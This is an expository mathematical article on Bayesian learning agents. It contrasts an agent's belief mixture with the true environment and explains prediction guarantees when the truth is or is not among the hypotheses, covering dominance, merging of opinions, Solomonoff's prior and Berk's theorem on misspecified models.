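# The agent's belief and the true environment: learning guarantees when the truth is, or is not, among the hypotheses

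## Two objects: the environment and the agent's belief about it

A learning agent, in the mathematical sense, is a procedure that takes actions, receives observations and rewards in return, and uses that experience to choose its later actions. The theory of such agents covers both programs that learn a video game from the screen and idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody could build but about which theorists can prove exact results. Models of such agents usually contain two probabilistic objects: the environment, which produces the observations and rewards, and the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments the agent considers possible.

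It is easy to confuse the agent's belief with the environment, partly because the belief is an average of many candidate environments and has the same mathematical form as a single one. The agent can calculate only with its belief, but the environment alone determines what happens next. Theorems about learning agents relate the belief to the environment, and many hold only if the true environment is among the candidates.

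Putting a probability distribution on the unknown part of a decision problem is an old idea. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a method for agents that learn from recorded data, credits it to Martin (1967) and Duff (2002).

### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model in a very general form. At each time step the agent takes an action a and then receives a percept e, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's illustration the agent is a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards come from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

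A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each next action after each history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The true environment, μ, is the one that generates the agent's percepts. Because the next percept may depend on the entire history, this definition is much more general than the usual textbook one, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action.

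A policy π and an environment ν together determine the probability of every history. The probability of history h when π interacts with ν, written ν^π(h), is the product, over all steps in h, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the percept.

The agent wants reward, and it usually counts early reward for more than late reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the value of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, as the expectation of

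(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie in that range.

All this assumes that the agent and the environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this assumption accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, which are themselves part of the environment.

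### The environment as an unobserved variable

The agent does not know μ. It works instead with a hypothesis class M, a countable set of candidate environments, and gives each hypothesis ν in M a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, so that the weights sum to one. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the candidates:

ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν^π(h), where the sum runs over all ν in M.

One way to understand this formula is to treat the environment as a variable with a definite value that the agent cannot observe. The agent then holds a joint distribution over which environment it is in and which history it will see. Kim and Lee use this construction in one of their proofs. They first draw an environment ν from the prior w, then let that environment generate the history h. The joint probability of the pair is w(ν) · ν^π(h), and summing over all environments gives ξ^π(h), the probability of the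 history alone.

Once the agent has seen a history, it conditions on it. By Bayes' rule the posterior weight of a hypothesis is its share of the total:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν^π(h) / ξ^π(h).

The policy's probabilities appear as the same factor in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The agent therefore gets evidence about the environment only from the percepts that follow its actions, not from its choice of actions. The agent can also update one step at a time, by multiplying each hypothesis's current weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest percept and then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

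To predict, the agent sums the environment out:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

The result, ξ, is a rule that turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next percept. That makes ξ formally an environment, so an agent can plan in it as if it were the real one. But ξ describes the agent's uncertainty and changes if the prior changes, while the true environment μ stays the same.

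The two-stage draw also need not have actually happened. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes that the agent knows the true environment is in the class, then defines the weight of ν as the prior probability that ν is the true environment. Without that assumption, Bayes' rule still applies to the weights, but it becomes questionable to interpret them as probabilities of being the true environment.

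### One payout from a slot machine

Suppose an agent plays the same slot machine every round and considers two hypotheses about which machine it is. Machine A pays out with probability 0.8 on each play, and machine B with probability 0.3. Each hypothesis has prior weight 1/2, so before the first play the mixture gives a payout probability of 0.55.

After the machine pays out, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of a payout under that hypothesis, which gives 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Dividing both by their sum, 0.55, gives posterior weights of 8/11 for A and 3/11 for B. The agent's probability of a payout on the next play is then 8/11 × 0.8 + 3/11 × 0.3, or about 0.66.

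This calculation does not depend on which machine is the true one. If it is A, the real chance of another payout is 0.8 and the prediction is too low. If it is B, the real chance is 0.3 and the prediction is much too high. If it is neither, say a machine C that pays half the time, the agent would still compute 8/11, 3/11 and 0.66 from the same observations. Its weights on A and B must sum to one, so it cannot give weight to any other machine, however badly both fit.

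An analyst who knows the true machine can answer questions that the agent cannot, such as how the weight on A will change on average over the first play. The weight rises to 8/11 after a payout and drops to 2/9 after a miss, so the average change depends on how often the machine really pays.

| What generates the payout | Chance of a payout | Agent's prediction after one payout | Average weight on A after one play |
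|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Machine B | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Machine C | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| The mixture ξ | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The last row gives the agent's own expectation, under which the average weight equals its starting value. Leike shows that, in general, a posterior weight is a martingale under the mixture ξ, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The agent expects to learn something, but it cannot expect a weight to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted that weight. The analyst, who averages under μ, does expect movement in a particular direction. The field's convergence theorems are also stated from the analyst's position, and describe how an agent that computes with ξ performs under μ.

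Practical systems use the same arithmetic. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains N neural networks to model how an environment behaves, starts with weight 1/N on each, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the network gave to what happened. It interprets each weight as the probability that the agent is in the process governed by that network. Taken literally, this assumes that one of the N networks matches the true environment exactly. But the networks are only learned approximations, so the true environment probably differs from all of them, as with machine C.

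### Hidden environments and hidden states

Whether the machine is A or B never changes, but other unknowns change while the agent acts, such as the position of a person who has walked out of a robot's view. The standard model for these is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a hidden state changes at every step with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives observations that depend on the state. The agent's belief is a distribution over the current state.

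A hidden environment is a hidden state that stays fixed throughout a run. In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) study problems in which the agent sees the current state q but does not know which of several transition rules governs the run. They rewrite such a problem as a POMDP whose state is the pair (q, e), where e labels the environment. The agent observes q but not e. Under action a, the state moves from (q, e) to (q′, e) with probability δₑ(q, a)(q′), as specified by environment e.

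An agent that becomes certain of a fixed environment stays certain. Suppose instead that the slot machine switches between two settings, A and B, with probability 0.1 after each play. An agent that knew the setting was A would be only 90 percent sure of it one play later. An agent that started with equal weights on A and B and saw one payout would put the chance of another at 0.64, instead of the 0.66 it would give if the setting were fixed, because the possible switch moves some of the weight back towards B.

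Bordais and Raskin show that a POMDP preserves certainty in this way exactly when the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out it is, never rises on average. For goals whose success the agent can observe, they can turn any such POMDP into a problem with a fixed hidden environment, though the new problem may be exponentially larger. The conversion is still worthwhile because, when the environment is fixed, they have an algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability of success for a broad class of goals on infinite runs. No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general.

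A fixed environment can still behave in changing ways. The switching machine is a single environment in the general sense, because it assigns a probability to the next payout after every history. Leike points out that one can write any environment as a POMDP with infinitely many states by letting the state be the whole history. An agent could therefore hold "a machine that switches" as one hypothesis beside "always A" and "always B". The setting would then change within that hypothesis, but the correct hypothesis would stay the same.

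### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each environment

A theorem can guarantee that an agent does well on average over environments drawn from the prior, or that it does well in every environment in the class. Bordais and Raskin call these the prior semantics and the universal semantics, and their card game example shows how much the two can differ.

A deck holds three cards, either two 1s and one 2 or one 1 and two 2s. The player sees one randomly drawn card and must guess which number appears twice. Guessing the number just seen wins with probability 2/3 with either deck, and no strategy guarantees a higher probability for both.

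Now let the player start with weight 1/4 on the deck with two 1s and 3/4 on the deck with two 2s. Drawing card 2 raises the weight on the second deck to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it only to 3/5. Card 2 remains the better guess either way, so the strategy that is best on average ignores the draw and always guesses 2. It wins with probability 3/4 on average, but it always loses if the deck has two 1s.

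Bordais and Raskin prove that the best success rate an agent can guarantee across all environments equals the best average success rate it can achieve under the least favorable prior. In the card game, this value is 2/3, and it is reached with a prior that weights the environments equally.

Bayesian results often hold on average over the prior. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the true parameter from the prior and bounds the Bayesian regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best policy, averaged over that draw. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments, is also optimal on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. Leike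 shows that a policy's value in the mixture ξ is the average of its values in the separate hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, so a policy that maximises this average can do poorly under hypotheses with little weight.

Kim and Lee, by contrast, require a policy's shortfall from the best possible value to eventually stay below a small tolerance, or at worst converge to that tolerance. This must hold in every environment in the class, with probability one in that environment.

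Sometimes an average guarantee can be converted into one for each environment, and the conversion costs a division by the prior weight. Let E be some bad event. The mixture's probability for E includes the term w(ν) · ν^π(E) and has no negative terms, so

ν^π(E) ≤ ξ^π(E) / w(ν).

If E has probability zero under the mixture, it has probability zero under every hypothesis, and Kim and Lee use the inequality this way. For events with a small but positive probability, the bound can be too weak to be useful. The player who always guesses 2 fails with probability 1/4 on average. Dividing by the weight of the neglected deck, also 1/4, gives a bound of 1, which holds trivially, and the player does fail with certainty in that deck. If the same player may draw as many cards as they like before guessing, they can bring both the average failure rate and the failure rate in each deck as close to zero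 as they wish.

### Realizable and misspecified settings

Dividing by w(ν) works only for environments with a nonzero prior weight. A setting is realizable if the true environment μ is in the hypothesis class M, and misspecified, or non-realizable, if it is not. If an agent considers only machines A and B, its setting is realizable when it faces machine A and misspecified when it faces machine C. More data cannot give C a positive weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by a number, so, as Leike observes, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence.

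Writers use "realizable" in two senses. In discussions of worst-case bounds, it means only that μ belongs to M. A single bound then covers every environment in the class and need not depend on prior weights. In Bayesian discussions, it often means that the guarantee scales with w(μ), which in effect treats the true environment as a draw from the prior. The true environment is such a draw when a designer trains an agent on randomly generated worlds and then tests it on another world from the same generator. For an agent in the open world, treating the environment as a draw from the prior is a strong assumption.

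Suppose the true environment μ is in the class but has a prior weight of only one in a million. A failure probability of one in a thousand under the agent's belief ξ then places no limit on the failure probability under μ. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one percent under μ, the analyst has to show that it is at most one in a hundred million under ξ. In an infinite class, the weights must become arbitrarily small because they sum to one, so no single factor converts a bound under ξ into a bound under every hypothesis.

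The condition that w(μ) is greater than zero is called a grain of truth. If every hypothesis in a countable class has positive weight, this condition holds exactly when μ is in the class. A continuous class can contain μ without giving it positive weight. For example, under a uniform prior over all possible biases of a coin, the true bias is in the class but has prior probability zero.

A grain of truth guarantees that the mixture's probability for any history is at least w(μ) times the true probability, however long the history grows. The agent with hypotheses A and B has no such lower bound when it faces machine C. After 100 plays with 50 payouts, its mixture gives the exact sequence of results about one twelve-thousandth of the probability that C gives it, and the ratio keeps shrinking as such results accumulate.

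Realizability is a stronger assumption when the class M is smaller. Leike regards it as rather weak if M contains all computable environments. But no computer can exactly carry out AIXI's planning over that class, and an agent that runs on real hardware uses fewer hypotheses, which makes the assumption much stronger.

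## Predicting a sequence when the truth is among the hypotheses

The simplest learner to analyse takes no actions. It observes a sequence of symbols, such as bits, and before each one assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Without actions, an environment is just a probability distribution over sequences. The true probability that the sequence begins with the string x is μ(x), and the probability under hypothesis ν is ν(x). The learner predicts with the mixture ξ, so its probability that symbol a follows x is ξ(xa) / ξ(x).

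The class of hypotheses is countable and contains μ. The guarantees need no other assumption about the source, so its symbols may depend on one another in any way and its pattern may change over time.

### The dominance inequality and the loss bound

The product w(μ) · μ(x) is one of the non-negative terms that add up to ξ(x), which gives the dominance inequality:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x.

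Suppose that, at each step, a predictor loses the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The next-symbol probabilities multiply to ξ(x), so the mixture's total loss on x is −ln ξ(x). A predictor that knew μ would lose −ln μ(x). The difference is ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), and by dominance it is at most −ln w(μ). Its average under μ, over the first n symbols, is the KL divergence Dₙ between μ and ξ, so

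Dₙ ≤ −ln w(μ) for every n.

Dₙ is also the sum of the expected KL divergences of the n predictions. These divergences are nonnegative, and their sum stays below a fixed number for every n, so they shrink to zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one under μ.

For the player who gives machines A and B equal weight and faces machine A, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, in total over infinitely many plays. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, the bound would be 13.8. Even such a small weight raises the bound only modestly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight.

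The bound limits the expected number of bad predictions but not when they occur, so some may come very late. With a prior weight of 1/1024, the total is at most 6.93, so the expected number of steps with a divergence above 0.01 is at most 693.

### Counting errors

Now suppose that the predictor always guesses the symbol with the highest mixture probability, and that the true source is deterministic, meaning μ gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence. When a guess is wrong, the correct symbol had probability at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w(μ), so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) errors. For example, a prior weight of 1/1024 allows at most 10 errors, since an eleventh would reduce the probability to at most 1/2048.

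For example, a predictor might start with 1,024 candidate sequences of equal weight, including the true one, and follow the majority of those that still fit the data. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so after ten errors only the true sequence is left.

If the source is random, even a predictor that knows μ makes errors, so the relevant quantity is how many more the mixture makes. Leike bounds the expected number of extra errors by 2D + 2√(2DE), where D is the total KL loss and E is the expected number of errors of the informed predictor. The square-root term accounts for sources that behave almost like fair coins, where a tiny error in the probabilities can change which symbol looks more likely. For binary sequences whose true probabilities stay at least ε away from 1/2, Leike proves a bound of D/ε. On machine A, ε is 0.3 and D is at most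 0.69, so the expected number of extra errors is at most 2.3 over an unlimited number of plays. The informed predictor, which always predicts a payout, is wrong on one play in five.

### Merging of beliefs about the whole future

A predictor can be accurate about the next symbol and completely wrong about the long run. Hutter's example is an observer who wants to know whether all ravens are black. Suppose they are, and the observer treats each raven as a random draw from a population with an unknown fraction of black birds, with a uniform prior over that fraction. After seeing n black ravens, the observer assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to the next k also being black. After 1,000 black ravens, this probability is 0.999 for the next raven, about 0.50 for the next thousand, and 0 for all future ravens. The probability that all future ravens are black stays at 0 however many black ravens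 the observer sees.

If the agent moves half of its prior weight to the single hypothesis that every raven is black, then after the same 1,000 ravens, the probability that all future ravens are black is 1001/1002.

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins explains the difference. The true distribution μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ if every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. These events can concern the entire infinite sequence, as "all ravens are black" does. If the condition holds, then with probability one under μ, the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to any event in the whole future, given the history so far, goes to zero. This is called strong merging. Dominance implies absolute continuity, because ξ(A) ≥ w(μ) · μ(A) for every event A. The uniform prior violates the condition because it gives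 probability zero to an event that is certain under μ.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem using the ratio Zₙ = μ(x)/ξ(x), where x is the first n symbols. Under ξ this ratio is a non-negative martingale, so it converges to a limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that Z is positive with probability one under μ. The distance between the two forecasts of the future equals the expected value of |Z − Zₙ| under ξ, given the history, divided by 2Zₙ. This distance goes to zero because the numerator does, while the denominator approaches a positive limit. Intuitively, if the two forecasts still differed substantially, future data would keep moving the ratio, so it could not converge.

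Predicting single symbols does not require strong merging, but strong merging lets agents that act learn the value of the policy they follow.

Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. Leike cites a partial converse that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994. If ξ gives positive probability to every finite string that μ can produce, and ξ merges strongly with μ, then μ must be absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) argues by contradiction. Without absolute continuity, there is a sequence of events Eₙ whose probabilities shrink to zero under ξ but stay above some fixed α > 0 under μ. If ξ merged with μ, there would be a time T at which the two agreed to within a small δ on the probability of every event, except after histories with total probability δ. Only finitely many histories have length T, and each has positive probability under ξ, so the probability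 of Eₙ under ξ shrinks to zero after each of them. The probability of Eₙ under μ would then fall to about 2δ, which is impossible if δ is small compared with α.

Two observers can merge with each other without merging with the truth. QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65 and two observers with smooth priors over its bias, one expecting mostly tails and the other mostly heads. Over 600 flips, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23, and both come to expect heads about 65 percent of the time. But each observer's distance from the true distribution stays at 1, its maximum, because both priors give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, which is certain under the true coin.

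### From dominance to weak dominance

Leike orders such conditions by how the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) behaves as the true sequence gets longer. The slower this ratio falls, the more the predictor learns.

| Condition | Ratio ξ/μ along the true sequence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Stays above one positive number, the same for all sequences | Strong merging, and a finite total KL loss |
| Absolute continuity | Does not go to zero, but how low it gets depends on the sequence | Strong merging |
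| Weak dominance | May go to zero, but more slowly than any exponential | Accurate predictions except in a vanishing fraction of steps |

Absolute continuity can hold without dominance. For example, suppose a source produces 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin, while the predictor treats it as a fair coin throughout. During an initial run of t ones, the ratio of the predictor's probability to the source's is (3/4)ᵗ, which has no positive lower bound over all t, so dominance fails. But the run ends with probability one, and the ratio never changes after that, so the predictor still merges strongly with the source. Leike shows that with absolute continuity in place of dominance, the bound on extra prediction errors gets worse only by terms in log log t, which is still below 3 after a million symbols.

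Under weak dominance, strong merging can fail. Suppose the true sequence consists entirely of ones, and the predictor gives probability 1 to a one at every step except steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives probability 1/2. The ratio of the predictor's probability for the sequence so far to its true probability halves at each of these steps, so it goes to zero, but only about as fast as t to the power −0.3. The predictor's forecast is off by 1/2 infinitely often, but only six times in the first million steps. Theorists call this pattern, in which errors occur at a vanishing fraction of steps, almost weak merging.

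Weak merging, which lies in between, requires accurate forecasts of the next symbol, or of any fixed number of coming symbols, at every step from some point on. The observer with the uniform prior over ravens merges weakly but not strongly with the truth. Weak merging is guaranteed if the factor by which the ratio changes at each step approaches 1.

### Solomonoff's class of all computable sources

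All the bounds so far require μ to be in the class, which is a reason to choose a very large class. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using every distribution that a computer program can calculate. This class is countable because there are only countably many programs. Its modern form also includes some rules whose values a program can only approximate from below. The probabilities of these rules sum to less than one, since a program may stop printing.

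The prior weight of a hypothesis ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Simple hypotheses get more weight, but every hypothesis gets some. Solomonoff's prior also has a more direct description. Feed a universal computer, one that can run any program, a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Then M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

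M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the weighted mixtures and the coin-tossing definition produce exactly the same class of predictors.

With these weights, the total loss on any computable source μ is at most K(μ) · ln 2, up to a constant, which is about as many bits as it takes to describe the source. If a 1,000-bit program prints a sequence, M(x) never falls below 2^(−1000) on that sequence, so by the halving argument the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors over the whole infinite sequence. This applies to the digits of π, which a fairly short program prints. Hutter shows that no other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by more than a constant.

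The general bound is often too high. In another of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe, so the general bound allows about a million errors. But once the predictor has seen the picture, the short instruction "repeat it" describes everything that follows, so Hutter's bound on the remaining errors is a small constant.

The convergence is fast in total but can be slow at individual steps. After n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a zero is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because the program "print ones, then a zero at position n" is only slightly longer than a description of n. For most n this probability is no more than about 1/n, but it is much higher when n is a large number with a very short description, such as 2²⁰. If the sequence records sunrises, the predicted chance of no sunrise is higher on day 1,048,576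 (2²⁰) than on most days near it. For any computable function that falls to zero, however slowly, the error exceeds it at infinitely many such steps, but these steps are rare enough that their errors have a finite sum.

K also depends on which universal computer defines program length. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This does not affect what happens in the limit, but Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than the translation program can be arbitrary.

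Researchers disagree about whether the class contains the truth. Hutter argues that finding an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that programs can compute anything a mechanical process can. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, treats the idea that all probabilities in the world are computable as a philosophical premise that one may reject.

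### A coin with an incomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and no program can print the digits of θ. The coin's distribution is then outside Solomonoff's class. This is the case for almost every θ, because there are only countably many programs.

The event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly θ has probability one under the true coin. These events are mutually exclusive for different values of θ, so a distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. For all but countably many biases, then, M gives the event probability zero, and absolute continuity fails. Since M gives positive probability to every finite string, the partial converse applies, and M does not merge strongly with the coin. Ryabko points out that no single distribution merges strongly with every coin.

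M still predicts the flips well, because its class contains a coin for every rational bias, including biases arbitrarily close to θ. If θ is near 0.6, a hypothesis that is off by 0.001 adds about two millionths of a unit of log-loss per flip, or about 2 units over a million flips. More precise hypotheses have longer descriptions and so lower prior weights, but this adds only a fixed amount of loss at the start, while the loss avoided by being more precise grows with every flip.

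Hutter turns this into a bound with the help of Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. The rule is a mixture of all coins under a uniform prior. It is also computable, so it is itself a hypothesis in Solomonoff's class, and M dominates it. Writing L for Laplace's rule, this gives

Dₙ(μ, M) ≤ Dₙ(μ, L) + K(L) · ln 2, up to a constant.

The loss of Laplace's rule grows like ½ ln n and is about 6.2 after a million flips of a coin with a bias near 0.6. M's loss exceeds this loss by at most a constant. M's total loss has no upper limit, unlike its loss on a coin with a computable bias, but its loss per flip goes to zero. In Leike's terms, M weakly dominates the coin's distribution and merges with it almost weakly.

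Having the truth in the class is therefore sufficient for good prediction, but not always necessary. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) applies the same method to much richer sources, starting with those in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. For each k, a mixture over a countable set of parameter values that comes arbitrarily close to every possible value predicts all such sources. Mixing these predictors over every k gives a predictor for all stationary sources, whose statistics do not change over time.

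Ryabko proves that for any class of sources, however large, and any predictor, some countable mixture of members of the class predicts almost as well. The mixture's loss is higher by at most about 8 log n on every source in the class.

M predicts the incomputable coin well because its hypotheses come arbitrarily close to the truth. A player who considers only machines A and B has no hypothesis close to machine C, so that player's loss on C grows in proportion to the number of plays.

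### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

No predictor succeeds on every sequence. For any predictor Q of binary sequences, we can build a sequence z one symbol at a time on which Q does badly. If Q gives 0 a probability below 1/2, the next symbol is 0. Otherwise it is 1. Q therefore never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its log-loss is at least ln 2 at every step, no better than if it had always given both symbols probability 1/2. Yet z is deterministic, and a predictor that used the same rule to compute each symbol would make no errors. Ryabko concludes that one can do no better than give all symbols equal probability at every step, unless one makes some assumption about the source or about the predictors used for comparison.

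The procedure that builds z runs Q and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so if Q is a computer program, the procedure is one too. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this to prove that a computable predictor which eventually predicts every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant. If the predictor were much simpler, its adversarial sequence would be among the sequences it has to predict.

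M also cannot be computable, because it learns to predict every computable sequence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is likewise uncomputable, although all its hypotheses are computable.

Computable predictors have weaker guarantees. Leike discusses one, the speed prior, which divides each program's weight by its running time. Suppose a program of length ℓ takes at most t² steps to print the first t symbols of a sequence. The speed prior then gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ)/t², so by the halving argument, it makes at most ℓ + 2 log₂ t errors. This bound is no longer fixed for all time, but it grows very slowly, reaching only about ℓ + 40 by the millionth symbol.

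Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that incomputability also weakens the usual defence against the objection that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary. That defence is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Defenders answer the separate objection that Solomonoff prediction is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge with one another, so a defender cannot rely on both replies at once.

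The construction of z also shows why enlarging the class cannot solve the problem. If Q is the mixture ξ of a countable class, its probability for the first t symbols of z is at most 2^(−t), which goes to zero. If z were in the class, dominance would keep that probability from falling below z's prior weight, so z must be outside the class. Adding z gives a new class with a new mixture, which another sequence defeats. For Solomonoff's class, the sequence that defeats M is incomputable, so someone who believes that the world is computable need not expect to meet it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) still rejects the label "universal", citing a generalised form of a diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It argues that every learning method, Bayesian or not, needs restrictive assumptions that let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

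## Predicting a coin when the truth is not among the hypotheses

In applied statistics, the truth is rarely among the hypotheses. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the literature on this problem, starts from the premise that the models in a Bayesian analysis almost never describe exactly how the data arose. A simple predictor of coin tosses shows much of what can then go wrong.

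### Laplace's rule on three sources

Laplace's rule, a uniform mixture over all coin biases, predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) after h heads in N tosses. Under every hypothesis in its class, the tosses are independent flips of one coin with a fixed bias. If the source is such a coin, the fraction of heads and the prediction both converge to its bias.

Now suppose the source strictly alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After an even number of tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. After an odd number, it gives heads slightly more than 1/2, although the next toss is certain to be tails. With more data, the prediction converges to 1/2 instead of following the pattern, because no hypothesis in the class lets one toss depend on another. Of all the fixed biases, 1/2 still has the lowest log-loss, ln 2 (about 0.69) per toss, but a predictor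 that used the pattern would have a log-loss of zero.

A third source produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time. At the end of each run, the rule makes these predictions:

| Run that has just ended | Tosses so far | Predicted probability that the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 0.667 |
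| 8 tails | 15 | 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 0.662 |

At the end of each run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. It then favors the wrong outcome for about the first third of the new run. In the run of 1,024 heads, for example, the rule gives tails the higher probability for the first 341 tosses. These errors never become rarer. The overall fraction of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the prediction never settles.

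### A posterior that never settles

The class of all coins always contains one that matches the observed fraction of heads, but a smaller class may not. Suppose the coin is fair and the predictor considers only two hypotheses, biases of 1/4 and 3/4, with equal prior weights.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log-odds therefore move up or down by ln 3, about 1.10, with equal probability at every toss. With probability one, this random walk passes every bound in both directions infinitely often. The predictor therefore alternates forever between believing that the bias is 3/4 and believing that it is 1/4, and comes arbitrarily close to certainty of each.

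Most of the time the predictor is nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10⁴⁷ to one for one hypothesis over the other. The chance that one of them has more than 99 percent of the weight after that many tosses is about 96 percent, although both are equally wrong.

Learning also makes the predictions worse here. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is the true probability. Once the posterior is close to either hypothesis, the expected log-loss is 0.84 per toss instead of 0.69.

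Adding the fair coin to the class cures the problem, even with a prior weight of only 1/1000. On average, each toss adds 0.144 nats of evidence for the fair coin over either rival, where a nat is the unit of log-loss under natural logarithms. The evidence against the better-fitting rival after N tosses is

0.144 N − 0.549 × |heads − tails|.

The difference between the numbers of heads and tails typically grows only like the square root of N, so the first term eventually dominates, though this may take many tosses. After 100 tosses, the posterior odds are about 1,770 to 1 in favour of the fair coin if 50 were heads, but still about 17 to 1 against it if 60 were heads.

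A hypothesis with a bias of 0.49 would stop the oscillation almost as quickly, even though it is false. The posterior oscillated because two hypotheses tied for best, and any single hypothesis that fits better than both breaks the tie.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result for observations drawn independently from one distribution μ. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from μ among those the prior does not exclude. Berk calls the set of these hypotheses the asymptotic carrier.

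For a finite class, the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Let ν* be a hypothesis nearest to μ, with finite divergence from it, and let ν be one farther away. The log-odds of ν against ν* start at their prior value, and each observation x adds ln(ν(x)/ν*(x)). The average of these terms converges to KL(μ, ν*) − KL(μ, ν), which is negative, so the odds of ν against ν* fall exponentially.

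For example, if the true bias is 0.6, the divergence is 0.054 nats for the hypothesis 3/4 and 0.274 nats for the hypothesis 1/4. The difference is 0.22 nats, so in the long run the odds in favour of 3/4 grow by a factor of about 1.25 per toss.

An infinite class needs further conditions, because some hypotheses may fit a given sample well by luck. The probabilities must vary continuously with the parameter, and the expected log-likelihood must be controlled over whole neighbourhoods of hypotheses, including the remote parts of an unbounded class. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. For these classes, the speed of convergence depends on how large the class is and how much prior weight lies close to the hypotheses nearest the truth.

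If several hypotheses tie, the theorem does not determine how the posterior divides its weight among them. Berk gives an example in which the posterior has no limit, as with the fair coin and the two hypotheses equally distant from it. A later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single hypothesis, again without assuming that the model is true.

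The condition on the source also matters. Alternating tosses are not independent draws, but each coin's average loss on them still converges, so the posterior under Laplace's rule concentrates at 1/2. On the doubling runs these averages keep oscillating, so no coin is nearest in the long run.

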